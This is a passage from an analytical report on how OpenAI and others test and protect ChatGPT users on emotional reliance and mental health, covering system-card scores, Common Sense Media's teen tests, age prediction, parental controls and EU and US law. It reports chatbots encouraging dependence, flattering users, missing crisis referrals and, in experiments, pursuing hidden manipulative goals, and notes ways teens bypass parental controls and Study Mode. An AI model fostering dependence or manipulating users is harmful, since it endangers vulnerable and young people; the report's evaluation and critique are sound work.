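A reply can pass these tests and still be cold or useless. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that the scores measure only whether the model violated the policy. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 card had "vanishingly little detail" about the tests beyond the names of the categories. OpenAI doesn't publish the conversations, so outsiders can't rerun the test or judge whether its policy sets the right limits.

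### The October 2025 results

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025 without either test, though it said then that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. The addendum compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. Scores rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. The score of 0.273 means that the August version broke the policy in nearly three-quarters of the mental-health conversations.

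In a blog post published the same day, OpenAI said that the share of replies showing its desired behaviour had risen from 27% to 92% for mental health and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. These figures match the addendum's scores with the decimals dropped, so they are probably the same results. If so, OpenAI described the same measurement as the absence of disallowed content in the addendum and as the presence of desired behaviour in the blog post, which is a stronger claim.

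OpenAI also measured the improvement in two other ways. The table shows, for each measure, how much the October version reduced unwanted replies. The figures for the automated test follow from the scores above.

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test on hard conversations | GPT-5, August version | 95% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT use | GPT-5, August version | About 80% fewer | 65% fewer |
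| Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer | 39% fewer |

The clinicians compared the new version with an older model, so their lower figures do not necessarily mean they judged it more strictly. But the automated test and the estimate from real use had the same baseline, and the update looked considerably better on the test.

The new version's higher score is not surprising, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the new version and to track its progress, so the score probably improved more than the model's actual handling of these conversations.

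Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies for this work and agreed with one another on only 71–77% of them. Coin tosses would agree half the time on yes-or-no questions, so the clinicians were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A score of 0.98 means that the grading model found almost no breaches of OpenAI's policy, not that 98% of clinicians would approve of the replies.

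### The scores since then

The table shows the two scores in later cards. Each row compares a new model with its predecessor using figures from the same card, because OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

| New model and date of card | Test | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October version (October 2025) | Fixed conversations | 0.976, up from 0.507 | 0.926, up from 0.273 |
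| GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) | Fixed conversations | 0.945, **down** from 0.986 | 0.883, **down** from 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking (November 2025) | Fixed conversations | 0.785, **down** from 0.812 | 0.684, up from 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | Simulated users | 0.985, up from 0.953 | 0.985, up from 0.975 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Simulated users | 0.981, **down** from 0.985 | 0.981, **down** from 0.985 |
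| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Simulated users | 0.963, **down** from 0.995 | 0.999, **down** from 1.000 |
| GPT-Live-1 (July 2026) | Real voice prompts | 0.82, **down** from 0.88 | 0.90, unchanged |
| GPT-Live-1 (July 2026) | Invented voice prompts | 0.91, up from 0.72 | 0.84, up from 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Simulated users | 0.953, up from 0.915 | 0.991, up from 0.820 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Simulated users | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher than GPT-5.6 Sol |

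Scores first fell within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as slightly worse than the October model on both measures. But the number of replies that broke the mental-health policy doubled, from 56 to 117 per 1,000, and the number that broke the emotional-reliance policy rose from 14 to 55 per 1,000.

OpenAI also compared the new models with the old ones in small live trials. Early results suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant replied slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but neither result was statistically reliable. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, early results showed with high confidence an improvement on emotional reliance, even though its test score had fallen. OpenAI released both models and said it would keep investigating.

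OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance changed between its October and November system card addenda. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in the October addendum and 0.688 in the November one. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change.

### From fixed conversations to simulated users

By early 2026, some of OpenAI's models scored so well on the older tests that those tests had little room left to measure progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a replacement in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies and responds to what the model says. For example, if the model encourages the user's belief that the neighbours are spies, the user can come back with a bigger conspiracy.

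The new version is a better test of how a conversation goes wrong, because any mistakes are the tested model's own and the grader checks every reply it writes, not just the last. The old version mostly tested whether a model could recover after an earlier model had behaved badly.

The new score is harder to interpret, though, because it counts replies rather than conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.953 on emotional reliance. If each reply had an independent 4.7% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 62% chance of at least one breach. At GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 0.985, the chance would be 26%. Breaches probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true shares may be lower. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one breach.

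A test also needs enough separate conversations to detect a change in a model's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the fall in the emotional reliance score from 0.995 to 0.963 was not statistically significant. This means breaches rose from 5 to 37 per 1,000 replies, and a few hundred independent replies from each model would normally be enough to detect that rise. Replies in the same conversation are not independent, so the test may have included many replies but too few conversations to detect even a sevenfold rise.

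OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested GPT-5.5 Instant with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of testing gave different results.

### When GPT-5.5 lost its high score

The most puzzling change in the series is a drop in GPT-5.5's scores when the model was already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives it 0.981 for both mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks later, gives it 0.820 for mental health and 0.915 for emotional reliance. On the mental-health test, breaches rose from 19 to 180 per 1,000 replies.

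OpenAI says in the later card that comparison scores come from recent snapshots of older models and may "vary slightly" from those it published before. A ninefold rise in breaches is more than a slight variation, and the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were identical in both cards to three decimal places.

There are two likely explanations. GPT-5.5 may have changed after its release, in which case people were talking to a model that handled mental-health conversations much worse than its launch card suggested. Or OpenAI may have changed the test or the grader and rescored only GPT-5.5, in which case the scores in its table can't be compared across columns.

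The revision also affects how the next model compares with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.953 on emotional reliance, which is better than GPT-5.5's revised score but worse than its original one. On self-harm, Sol scored 0.856, slightly below GPT-5.5's revised 0.868 and far below GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.977.

OpenAI has since renamed the score "safe", though it still means the share of replies that do not break policy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra also improved on emotional reliance in separate tests for users under 18, which apply stricter rules. For example, the model should not role-play romance with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for young users switched on, so the results cannot be compared with the adult scores.

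### A safety bar without a number

None of these cards gives a minimum score for emotional reliance or mental health that a model must reach before release. In several of the 2026 cards, OpenAI says it tests models to make sure they meet its "safety bar", but it does not give a number for that bar in these categories. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-Live-1 with lower emotional-reliance scores than their predecessors.

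The closest thing to a trigger is in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, where OpenAI estimates how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use. OpenAI says that if it saw a more substantial deterioration in the most serious categories, it would "investigate further" and take a more cautious view of the model, but it does not commit to holding the model back.

There is a fair case against a fixed pass mark. OpenAI fills these tests with conversations that its models get wrong, and makes the tests harder as the models improve. A company that had to score 0.95 would have a reason to stop looking for difficult cases. Test scores also disagree with live trials in some cases, which suggests that a small drop in score is sometimes noise.

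A lab could avoid both problems by comparing each new model with the one it replaces, on the same conversations and on the same day. It could then promise not to release a model that is significantly worse unless a live trial shows otherwise. OpenAI already collects both kinds of evidence, so it would mainly need to add the promise. Google already sets thresholds of some kind for child safety, which shows that they are workable outside a catastrophic-risk framework.

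### Hard cases and ordinary use

OpenAI says in nearly every system card that error rates on these tests are not representative of ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking broke the emotional-reliance policy in 1.5% of its replies to simulated users, but OpenAI estimated that it would do so in about 0.01% of replies in ordinary use.

To make such estimates, OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and deletes the last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and an automatic grader labels it. OpenAI later used a revised version of this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give disallowed mental-health replies about 40% less often than GPT-5.5, a drop from 0.03% to 0.02%.

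These low rates depend heavily on what OpenAI divides by. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, code or homework, where emotional reliance rarely arises. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. If all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's estimated policy breaches occurred in replies to such messages, about a third of those replies would break the policy.

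The true figure is probably quite different, because the two estimates come from different months and models, and a model can encourage attachment in someone who has shown no sign of it. But even with a rate of one in 10,000 across all replies, the rate could still be much higher among the people most at risk. OpenAI would need to report the rate within emotionally sensitive conversations to show whether it is.

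OpenAI's voice model results varied with the source of the test prompts. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, with the older voice model on two tests of emotional reliance. GPT-Live-1 scored much better on prompts that OpenAI created from its own policies. It scored slightly lower on prompts from real users, but that difference was not statistically significant.

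OpenAI explains that real conversations are more ambiguous than invented prompts, have longer histories and include people who keep pushing the model towards a bad reply. Failures in them may be subtler and less severe. The invented prompts cover rare dangers that a sample of real conversations might miss, but success on them "may not translate to production behavior". The same caution applies to any test written by people who know the rules, since someone in distress may use slang, mention several problems at once or never name the one that matters.

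### Graders make mistakes

A grading model can misclassify conversations, and these errors matter more as scores approach 1. Suppose a chatbot breaks the policy in 20 of 1,000 replies. If the grader misses a quarter of those and wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, it will report 25 breaches, of which 15 are real and 10 are mistakes. With the same grader, a rival with only 10 real breaches would have about 17 reported. The rival still scores better, but more than half of its reported breaches are grading errors.

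OpenAI has found errors like this in its own results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Someone had to read the conversations to find that out. Emotional reliance is harder to check this way, because even a careful reader may not be sure whether a kind reply encourages reliance.

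### What one conversation can't show

Dependence usually develops over many conversations, but OpenAI tests one conversation at a time. Suppose a man talks to ChatGPT for an hour every evening for 40 evenings after his divorce. Each time, its replies are kind, encourage him to ring his brother and break no rules. A grader could give all 40 conversations full marks even though the man has stopped ringing his brother by the end.

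A simulated user does not help much in testing for emotional dependence, because it has no real relationships and does not come back lonelier the next evening. OpenAI's estimates from ordinary use have the same weakness, because the new model writes only one reply in a conversation that another model conducted. OpenAI therefore can't see how the new model would have shaped the relationship with the user.

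OpenAI has begun to combine warning signs from across a person's chats, using a feature called "safety context". It tested Astra with this feature on conversations in the related areas of self-harm and violence. A similar approach could help a model detect that someone has talked to it for five hours a day all month, but it would require the company to track people's emotional lives, and some users would reasonably object.

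Following real people, as Kirk and colleagues did for four weeks, is a better way to measure dependence than automated tests. Such a trial is hard to fit between releases. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out only eight weeks apart, and a four-week trial would have taken up half of that time before anyone had analysed the results. A lab could still run one after release, or once a year on its most popular model, and use the results to decide which replies its automated tests should penalise. Unless trials inform the tests in this way, a good score shows that a model avoids what OpenAI thinks causes dependence, but doesn't show that the model causes less dependence.

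### Sycophancy and the other labs' tests

OpenAI's scores for reliance and mental health also leave out much of what people mean by sycophancy. If a woman describes an argument with her husband and the chatbot agrees that he is entirely to blame, it may have given bad advice without encouraging dependence or affirming a delusion. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it had made significant advances in minimising sycophancy. The cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell from them whether the improvement lasted.

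Anthropic's sycophancy test of Claude Opus 4.7 is more relevant to the argument about the husband because it covers ordinary bad advice, which OpenAI's tests for delusions and reliance were not designed to catch. But like OpenAI's fixed conversations, it measures only how well a model recovers from an older model's mistakes.

Unlike either of these tests, Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments use human participants. The company can therefore measure whether a conversation with Gemini changed what someone believed or did, whereas a grading model can only assess the text. But the experiments give Gemini a hidden goal and measure its success, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a lonely person simply enjoys talking to it.

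The three approaches would work well together. A lab could use simulated users to find the conversations in which its model behaves worst, real conversations to see how often these arise, and volunteers to learn how they affect people over time. At present, each lab largely lacks what another does well. Because the labs also use different conversations and graders, nobody can tell from the results whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is safest for someone who is lonely or unwell.

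### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests could fill some of this gap, and in 2025 they were less favourable than the labs' own accounts. The Guardian's *ChatGPT 'Upgrade' Giving More Harmful Answers Than Previously, Tests Find* (2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and its predecessor prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The group found that GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as an advance in safety, gave more harmful answers.

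OpenAI's figures, published two weeks later, partly supported the critics. The August version of GPT-5 had done very badly on the new mental-health test, and it broke policy in about a fifth of its replies to a difficult set of requests for self-harm instructions. But the October addendum did not include GPT-4o, so it could not show whether GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI had already replaced the August version as ChatGPT's default by the time the Guardian's story appeared on 13 October.

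Meta made a similar point about timing after Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, tested how chatbots respond to teenagers. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, which covers the results, Meta said the testing took place before it introduced important updates for teenagers. Meta added that it trains its models not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways, and to direct them to expert help.

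Such replies may well be true, but they also make outside criticism easy to set aside. A careful study takes weeks or months, and a lab can change its model in the meantime. The revised scores for GPT-5.5 suggest that testers may not be able to identify which version they have, even from the model's name.

Labs could make independent tests more useful by keeping dated versions of their models available to researchers after the public has switched to newer ones. They could also publish their grading instructions, as Sharma and colleagues did, along with some invented conversations, which would not expose anyone's private chats. Outsiders could then check whether a new version had fixed the problem, including on conversations the lab had never seen.

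## What protections do users get, and do they work?

ChatGPT has protections that OpenAI's system-card tests mostly don't cover. The app can move a distressed person's conversation to another model, suggest a break, estimate whether a user is under 18, or alert a parent. The evidence on whether these features work comes mainly from OpenAI, which reports large improvements, and from Common Sense Media, which rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s in October 2026.

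### When someone is in distress

OpenAI trains its models to point people towards friends, family or professional help, and to give a helpline number if someone may be suicidal. ChatGPT can also move sensitive conversations to a model that handles them more safely. For example, it can switch models when a student who asked for help with an essay writes that she has stopped eating and sees no point in going on, but only if it detects that the message is sensitive.

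OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its new model and added safeguards had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The changes came close together, so the estimate does not show how much rerouting or helpline numbers contributed. It also measures what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone called a helpline.

Long conversations had been a known weakness. OpenAI tested its latest models on long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that the models stayed over 95% reliable. It did not say whether that meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations, which makes a large difference in a chat of 100 messages.

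ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI promised teenagers more frequent reminders in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). But testers for Common Sense Media's October assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts over three hours across different chats saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could talk all evening without seeing one.

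### Estimating a user's age

ChatGPT applies its teen protections to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17. Some teenagers lie about their age, so in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages as well. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a model uses signals such as the account's age, when the person uses it and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience.

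ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that it had classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million under-18 users a week, so at that rate it would treat about 12 million of them as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given teen restrictions and worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If 900 million are adults, misclassifying 1% of them would affect 9 million people.

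Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can correct the error by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has much less reason to correct the error. According to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, parental controls and alerts stop if OpenAI wrongly decides that a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's has become an adult. OpenAI notifies the parent, but only the teenager can verify their age.

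Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would recognise a young teenager on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and also said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged this in its replies, but it never switched an account to the teen version.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said it deliberately waits for several signals before switching an account to the teen version, which can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it applies some extra content protections, but these are weaker than the teen version's. The accounts might therefore have switched in the second week. Waiting avoids restricting adults who mention being 13 in a joke or a story. But an adult can undo a mistaken switch with a selfie, while a 13-year-old could spend two weeks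 with weaker protection.

### What parents can do

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off voice or image generation, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but cannot read the teenager's chats.

Teenagers can also get round the controls. Consumer Reports notes that they can open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in. They can also unlink their account, though the parent gets a notification. Common Sense Media found that changing a device's time zone bypassed the blocked hours.

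OpenAI did not say in its July and August 2026 announcements on teen safety how many families have linked accounts. Common Sense Media warns in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. According to The Journal, OpenAI says it wants the teen version to be safe even without them. An advocate from the campaign group Fairplay objected that limits on ChatGPT's long-term memory, which he considers among the most important safeguards, still apply only if a parent turns them on.

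### How Common Sense Media tested the teen version

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a set of protections and learning features within ChatGPT, rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. It repeated the tests from 25 August to 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Testers then checked whether ChatGPT's replies provided one.

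This shows what changed between the two periods, but not why. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second period, which may explain some of the differences. The group acknowledges this, and says it did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored replies.

Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play, and generally did not provide self-harm methods or restrictive diets. Clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound, and sometimes better than in July. The group's objections concerned age prediction, crisis referrals, parental alerts, friend-like conversation and a feature for studying.

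### Missed referrals and missing alerts

The table shows what ChatGPT included in its replies to the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

| Included in the reply | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
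| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in about 52 of the 201 cases after the teen version launched, compared with about 46 before, so most of this problem predates the launch. The share of replies that named a hotline changed more, falling from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rising from 4% to 58% on substance use.

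OpenAI responded that, in its own larger dataset, hotlines were shown to under-18s more often over the same period. Both findings could be true, because ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the experts thought did not need any. More hotlines in conversations like those would raise OpenAI's total without helping anyone in a crisis. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which ChatGPT offers appropriate help.

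The most heated dispute was about parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and played teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. The group's longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

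OpenAI says alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked, and it added this to a help page after reviewing a draft of the assessment. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's explanation probably accounts for some of the missing alerts. It also weakens the group's conclusion that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, because the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for weeks. The accounts linked for more than three hours are better evidence, but the group does not say exactly how many there were. In any case, a parent who links accounts on the evening they become worried may get no alerts that night.

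### A friendly chatbot and a homework shortcut

Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT with 168 prompts about ordinary teenage life and relationships. Its replies were mostly similar before and after the launch. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It usually suggested talking to a trusted adult when a teenager described trouble with another person, but rarely when the worry was about the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

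OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in tests for under-18s, but those tests may apply a different standard. A reply can sound like a friend without claiming to replace real ones, and nobody has shown how much that tone contributes to dependence in teenagers.

The fifth failure is less serious. Study Mode guides students through homework instead of doing it for them, and parents can set hours when new chats start in that mode. Teenagers can leave Study Mode by deleting a short tag from their message. When the tag was deleted in the test, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility is intentional.

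Common Sense Media bases its overall rating on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, rather than on an average of these results. It expects ChatGPT to recognise and respond to at least 95% of the cases that call for a crisis resource. ChatGPT fell short of that threshold on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on eating disorders. OpenAI has not published a similar threshold for its own mental-health tests. OpenAI disputes Common Sense Media's method and says the results do not reflect how its protections work in practice.

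The group has its own interests, since it campaigns for children's safety online and takes funding from companies whose products it rates. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) discloses that OpenAI is one of these funders. The group's figures on replies are detailed enough to take seriously, but they describe how ChatGPT responded to invented teenagers and don't measure how many real ones were harmed.

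### What other chatbots offer

ChatGPT's protections are better documented than those of its rivals. Anthropic uses advice from crisis specialists when it trains Claude. Anthropic says it also runs classifiers, which are versions of Claude that check live conversations for specific breaches of the company's rules. If one detects a problem, the company can add instructions to steer Claude's reply or, occasionally, stop the reply. Anthropic's examples of steering concern spam and malware, so they are little evidence of how well steering works for someone in distress.

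In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental-health support. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but they often failed to recognise other mental-health conditions. Common Sense Media also found, in a separate assessment, that Meta AI's safety systems regularly failed teenagers in crisis. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised Grok for having weak guardrails and doing a poor job of identifying users under 18.

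The table gives examples of each chatbot's protections, not a full list.

| Chatbot | Examples of protections | Common Sense Media's rating or finding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rerouting, helplines, break reminders, age prediction, parental controls, teen version | Unacceptable risk for under-18s (October 2026) |
| Claude | Training informed by crisis specialists; live classifiers | Unsafe for teenagers' mental-health support (November 2025) |
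| Gemini | Child-safety thresholds before launch | Unsafe for teenagers' mental-health support (November 2025) |
| Meta AI | Training to direct teenagers to expert help | Unsafe for teenagers' mental-health support (November 2025) |
| Grok | Content guardrails, which testers found weak | Not safe for teenagers (January 2026) |

The ratings come from different tests, so they do not show which chatbot is safest. The findings on Claude, Gemini and Meta AI date from November 2025, and Anthropic and Google have released new models since then.

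### How these protections differ from a release gate

Product protections often arrive long after release, unlike the safeguards that a capability threshold requires. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT almost three years after making it public. Stephen Balkam, founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, described the controls to Consumer Reports as "a kind of retrofitting".

OpenAI can also change product protections without telling users. It announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August, but they did not start until 10 September, and Common Sense Media found no message telling parents when the alerts had started. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. A parent could not have known this without running the same prompts before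 and after the launch.

Many of these features are part of the app, so they may not reach people who use the same model elsewhere. OpenAI describes age prediction as a feature of ChatGPT's consumer plans. A company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model gets the model's trained behaviour, but may have to add its own age checks, break reminders and parental alerts. OpenAI publishes safety tools for developers. A capability threshold, by contrast, applies to the model itself, so a lab has to consider developers' access as well.

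The biggest difference is what a lab must conclude before release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must document its safeguards and find that they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Its announcement of the teen version contains no comparable finding about the remaining risk, such as how many serious disclosures the alerts were likely to miss and why that number was acceptable. Common Sense Media says OpenAI has not published the safety data on each feature that outsiders would need to check its claims.

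OpenAI judges its own safeguards under the framework too, but a written finding gives outsiders a specific claim to test and staff something to cite if the safeguards later fail.

### The case for acting after release

Labs can reasonably argue that an app can respond to problems no pre-release test would reveal, such as a teenager talking to it until 3 a.m. every night for a week. The app can also treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult, while a decision about whether to release a model applies to both.

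OpenAI also argues that teenagers would lose out if they were kept away from AI. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity, and compares a ban to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they were 18. If only a small share of users are at risk, protections aimed at them may do more good than withholding a model from everyone.

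Product changes can also be quick. Referrals to hotlines for substance use rose within weeks, while a new framework might take months. However, referrals to hotlines for depression nearly disappeared over the same weeks. A lab that relies on fast changes needs equally fast checks on every condition it covers, including those an update was not supposed to affect.

A lab can set a standard that its protections must meet before launch and still improve them after release. OpenAI already aims to send its alerts within an hour. It could promise not to launch a teen version until alerts met that target in, for instance, 95% of test cases, and keep improving them afterward.

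### Warmth, long sessions and revenue

Product protections depend on whether a company is willing to make its product less absorbing. Doing so can hurt its business, since people often like the behaviour that worries researchers, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with sycophancy.

PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* quotes Sam Altman describing young people who feel unable to make any decision without ChatGPT. Altman said this "feels really bad to me" and that OpenAI was trying to work out what to do.

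OpenAI's figures suggest that very long sessions are unusual. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2% talk to it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But 2% of 100 million under-18s would still be 2 million people, and these heavy users are the ones who most need break reminders.

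OpenAI's business incentives are mixed. Long conversations use more computing power, so a subscriber who talks all night may cost the company money. But people who feel attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel, and ChatGPT shows adverts to some adults. OpenAI says it does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and Common Sense Media saw none on its free teen accounts. Moving free accounts to the teen version could therefore reduce OpenAI's advertising revenue, which gives it a small financial reason not to move them too quickly. There is no evidence that this has influenced its age checks.

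In the tests, some features designed to improve or promote ChatGPT appeared at bad moments. Deep into a conversation with a tester playing a teenager with psychosis, ChatGPT prompted the tester to choose which of two replies they preferred. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating. These requests look more like careless design than deliberate exploitation, but a company that put safety first would switch them off during a crisis.

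ChatGPT also often ended its replies to teenagers in crisis with an offer to keep talking, even though it no longer asked most of the safety questions. If OpenAI removed the questions to make ChatGPT less engrossing, it removed a more useful reason to continue the conversation than the offers it kept.

A clearer conflict arose over OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's well-being advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Members feared it would encourage emotional dependence and that minors would get round the age checks. OpenAI had already told the board, which could advise on the launch but not stop it, that it intended to go ahead. The company later postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming.

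OpenAI could test whether break reminders help users, and what they cost the company, by showing more of them to a random half of its heaviest users for a month. It could then compare how long people in each group used ChatGPT, how lonely they felt and how many cancelled their subscriptions.

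## Which laws reach the harms that the frameworks leave out?

OpenAI can weaken ChatGPT's break reminders or parental alerts at any time unless a law requires them. European law now explicitly covers harmful manipulation, while American laws on frontier AI mostly cover the same disasters as the labs' own frameworks. Emotional dependence, delusions and suicide fall mainly under newer laws on companion chatbots and much older laws on dangerous products.

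| Law | What it covers | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Manipulation likely to cause someone significant harm | National authorities | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
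| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
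| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission | Mainly orders to change, with fines for breaking them |
| Injury law | Deaths and injuries of individuals | Injured people and their families | Damages |

### Harmful manipulation in the EU code

The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that describes how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use this as evidence that it complies with the Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text.

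Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these a "mandatory floor", because signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that helped someone deceive a finance minister before a budget could qualify, even though the minister was the only target. A chatbot whose ordinary friendliness led a lonely man to withdraw from his friends probably would not, because nobody set out to distort his behaviour.

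For each of the four risks, a signatory has to:

1. Write scenarios for how its model could cause the harm.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Compare the results with limits it has set, leaving a margin for error.
4. Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable, or add safeguards and assess it again.
5. Send a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

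For manipulation, this amounts to a release gate, which OpenAI's own framework has lacked since the company removed persuasion from it.

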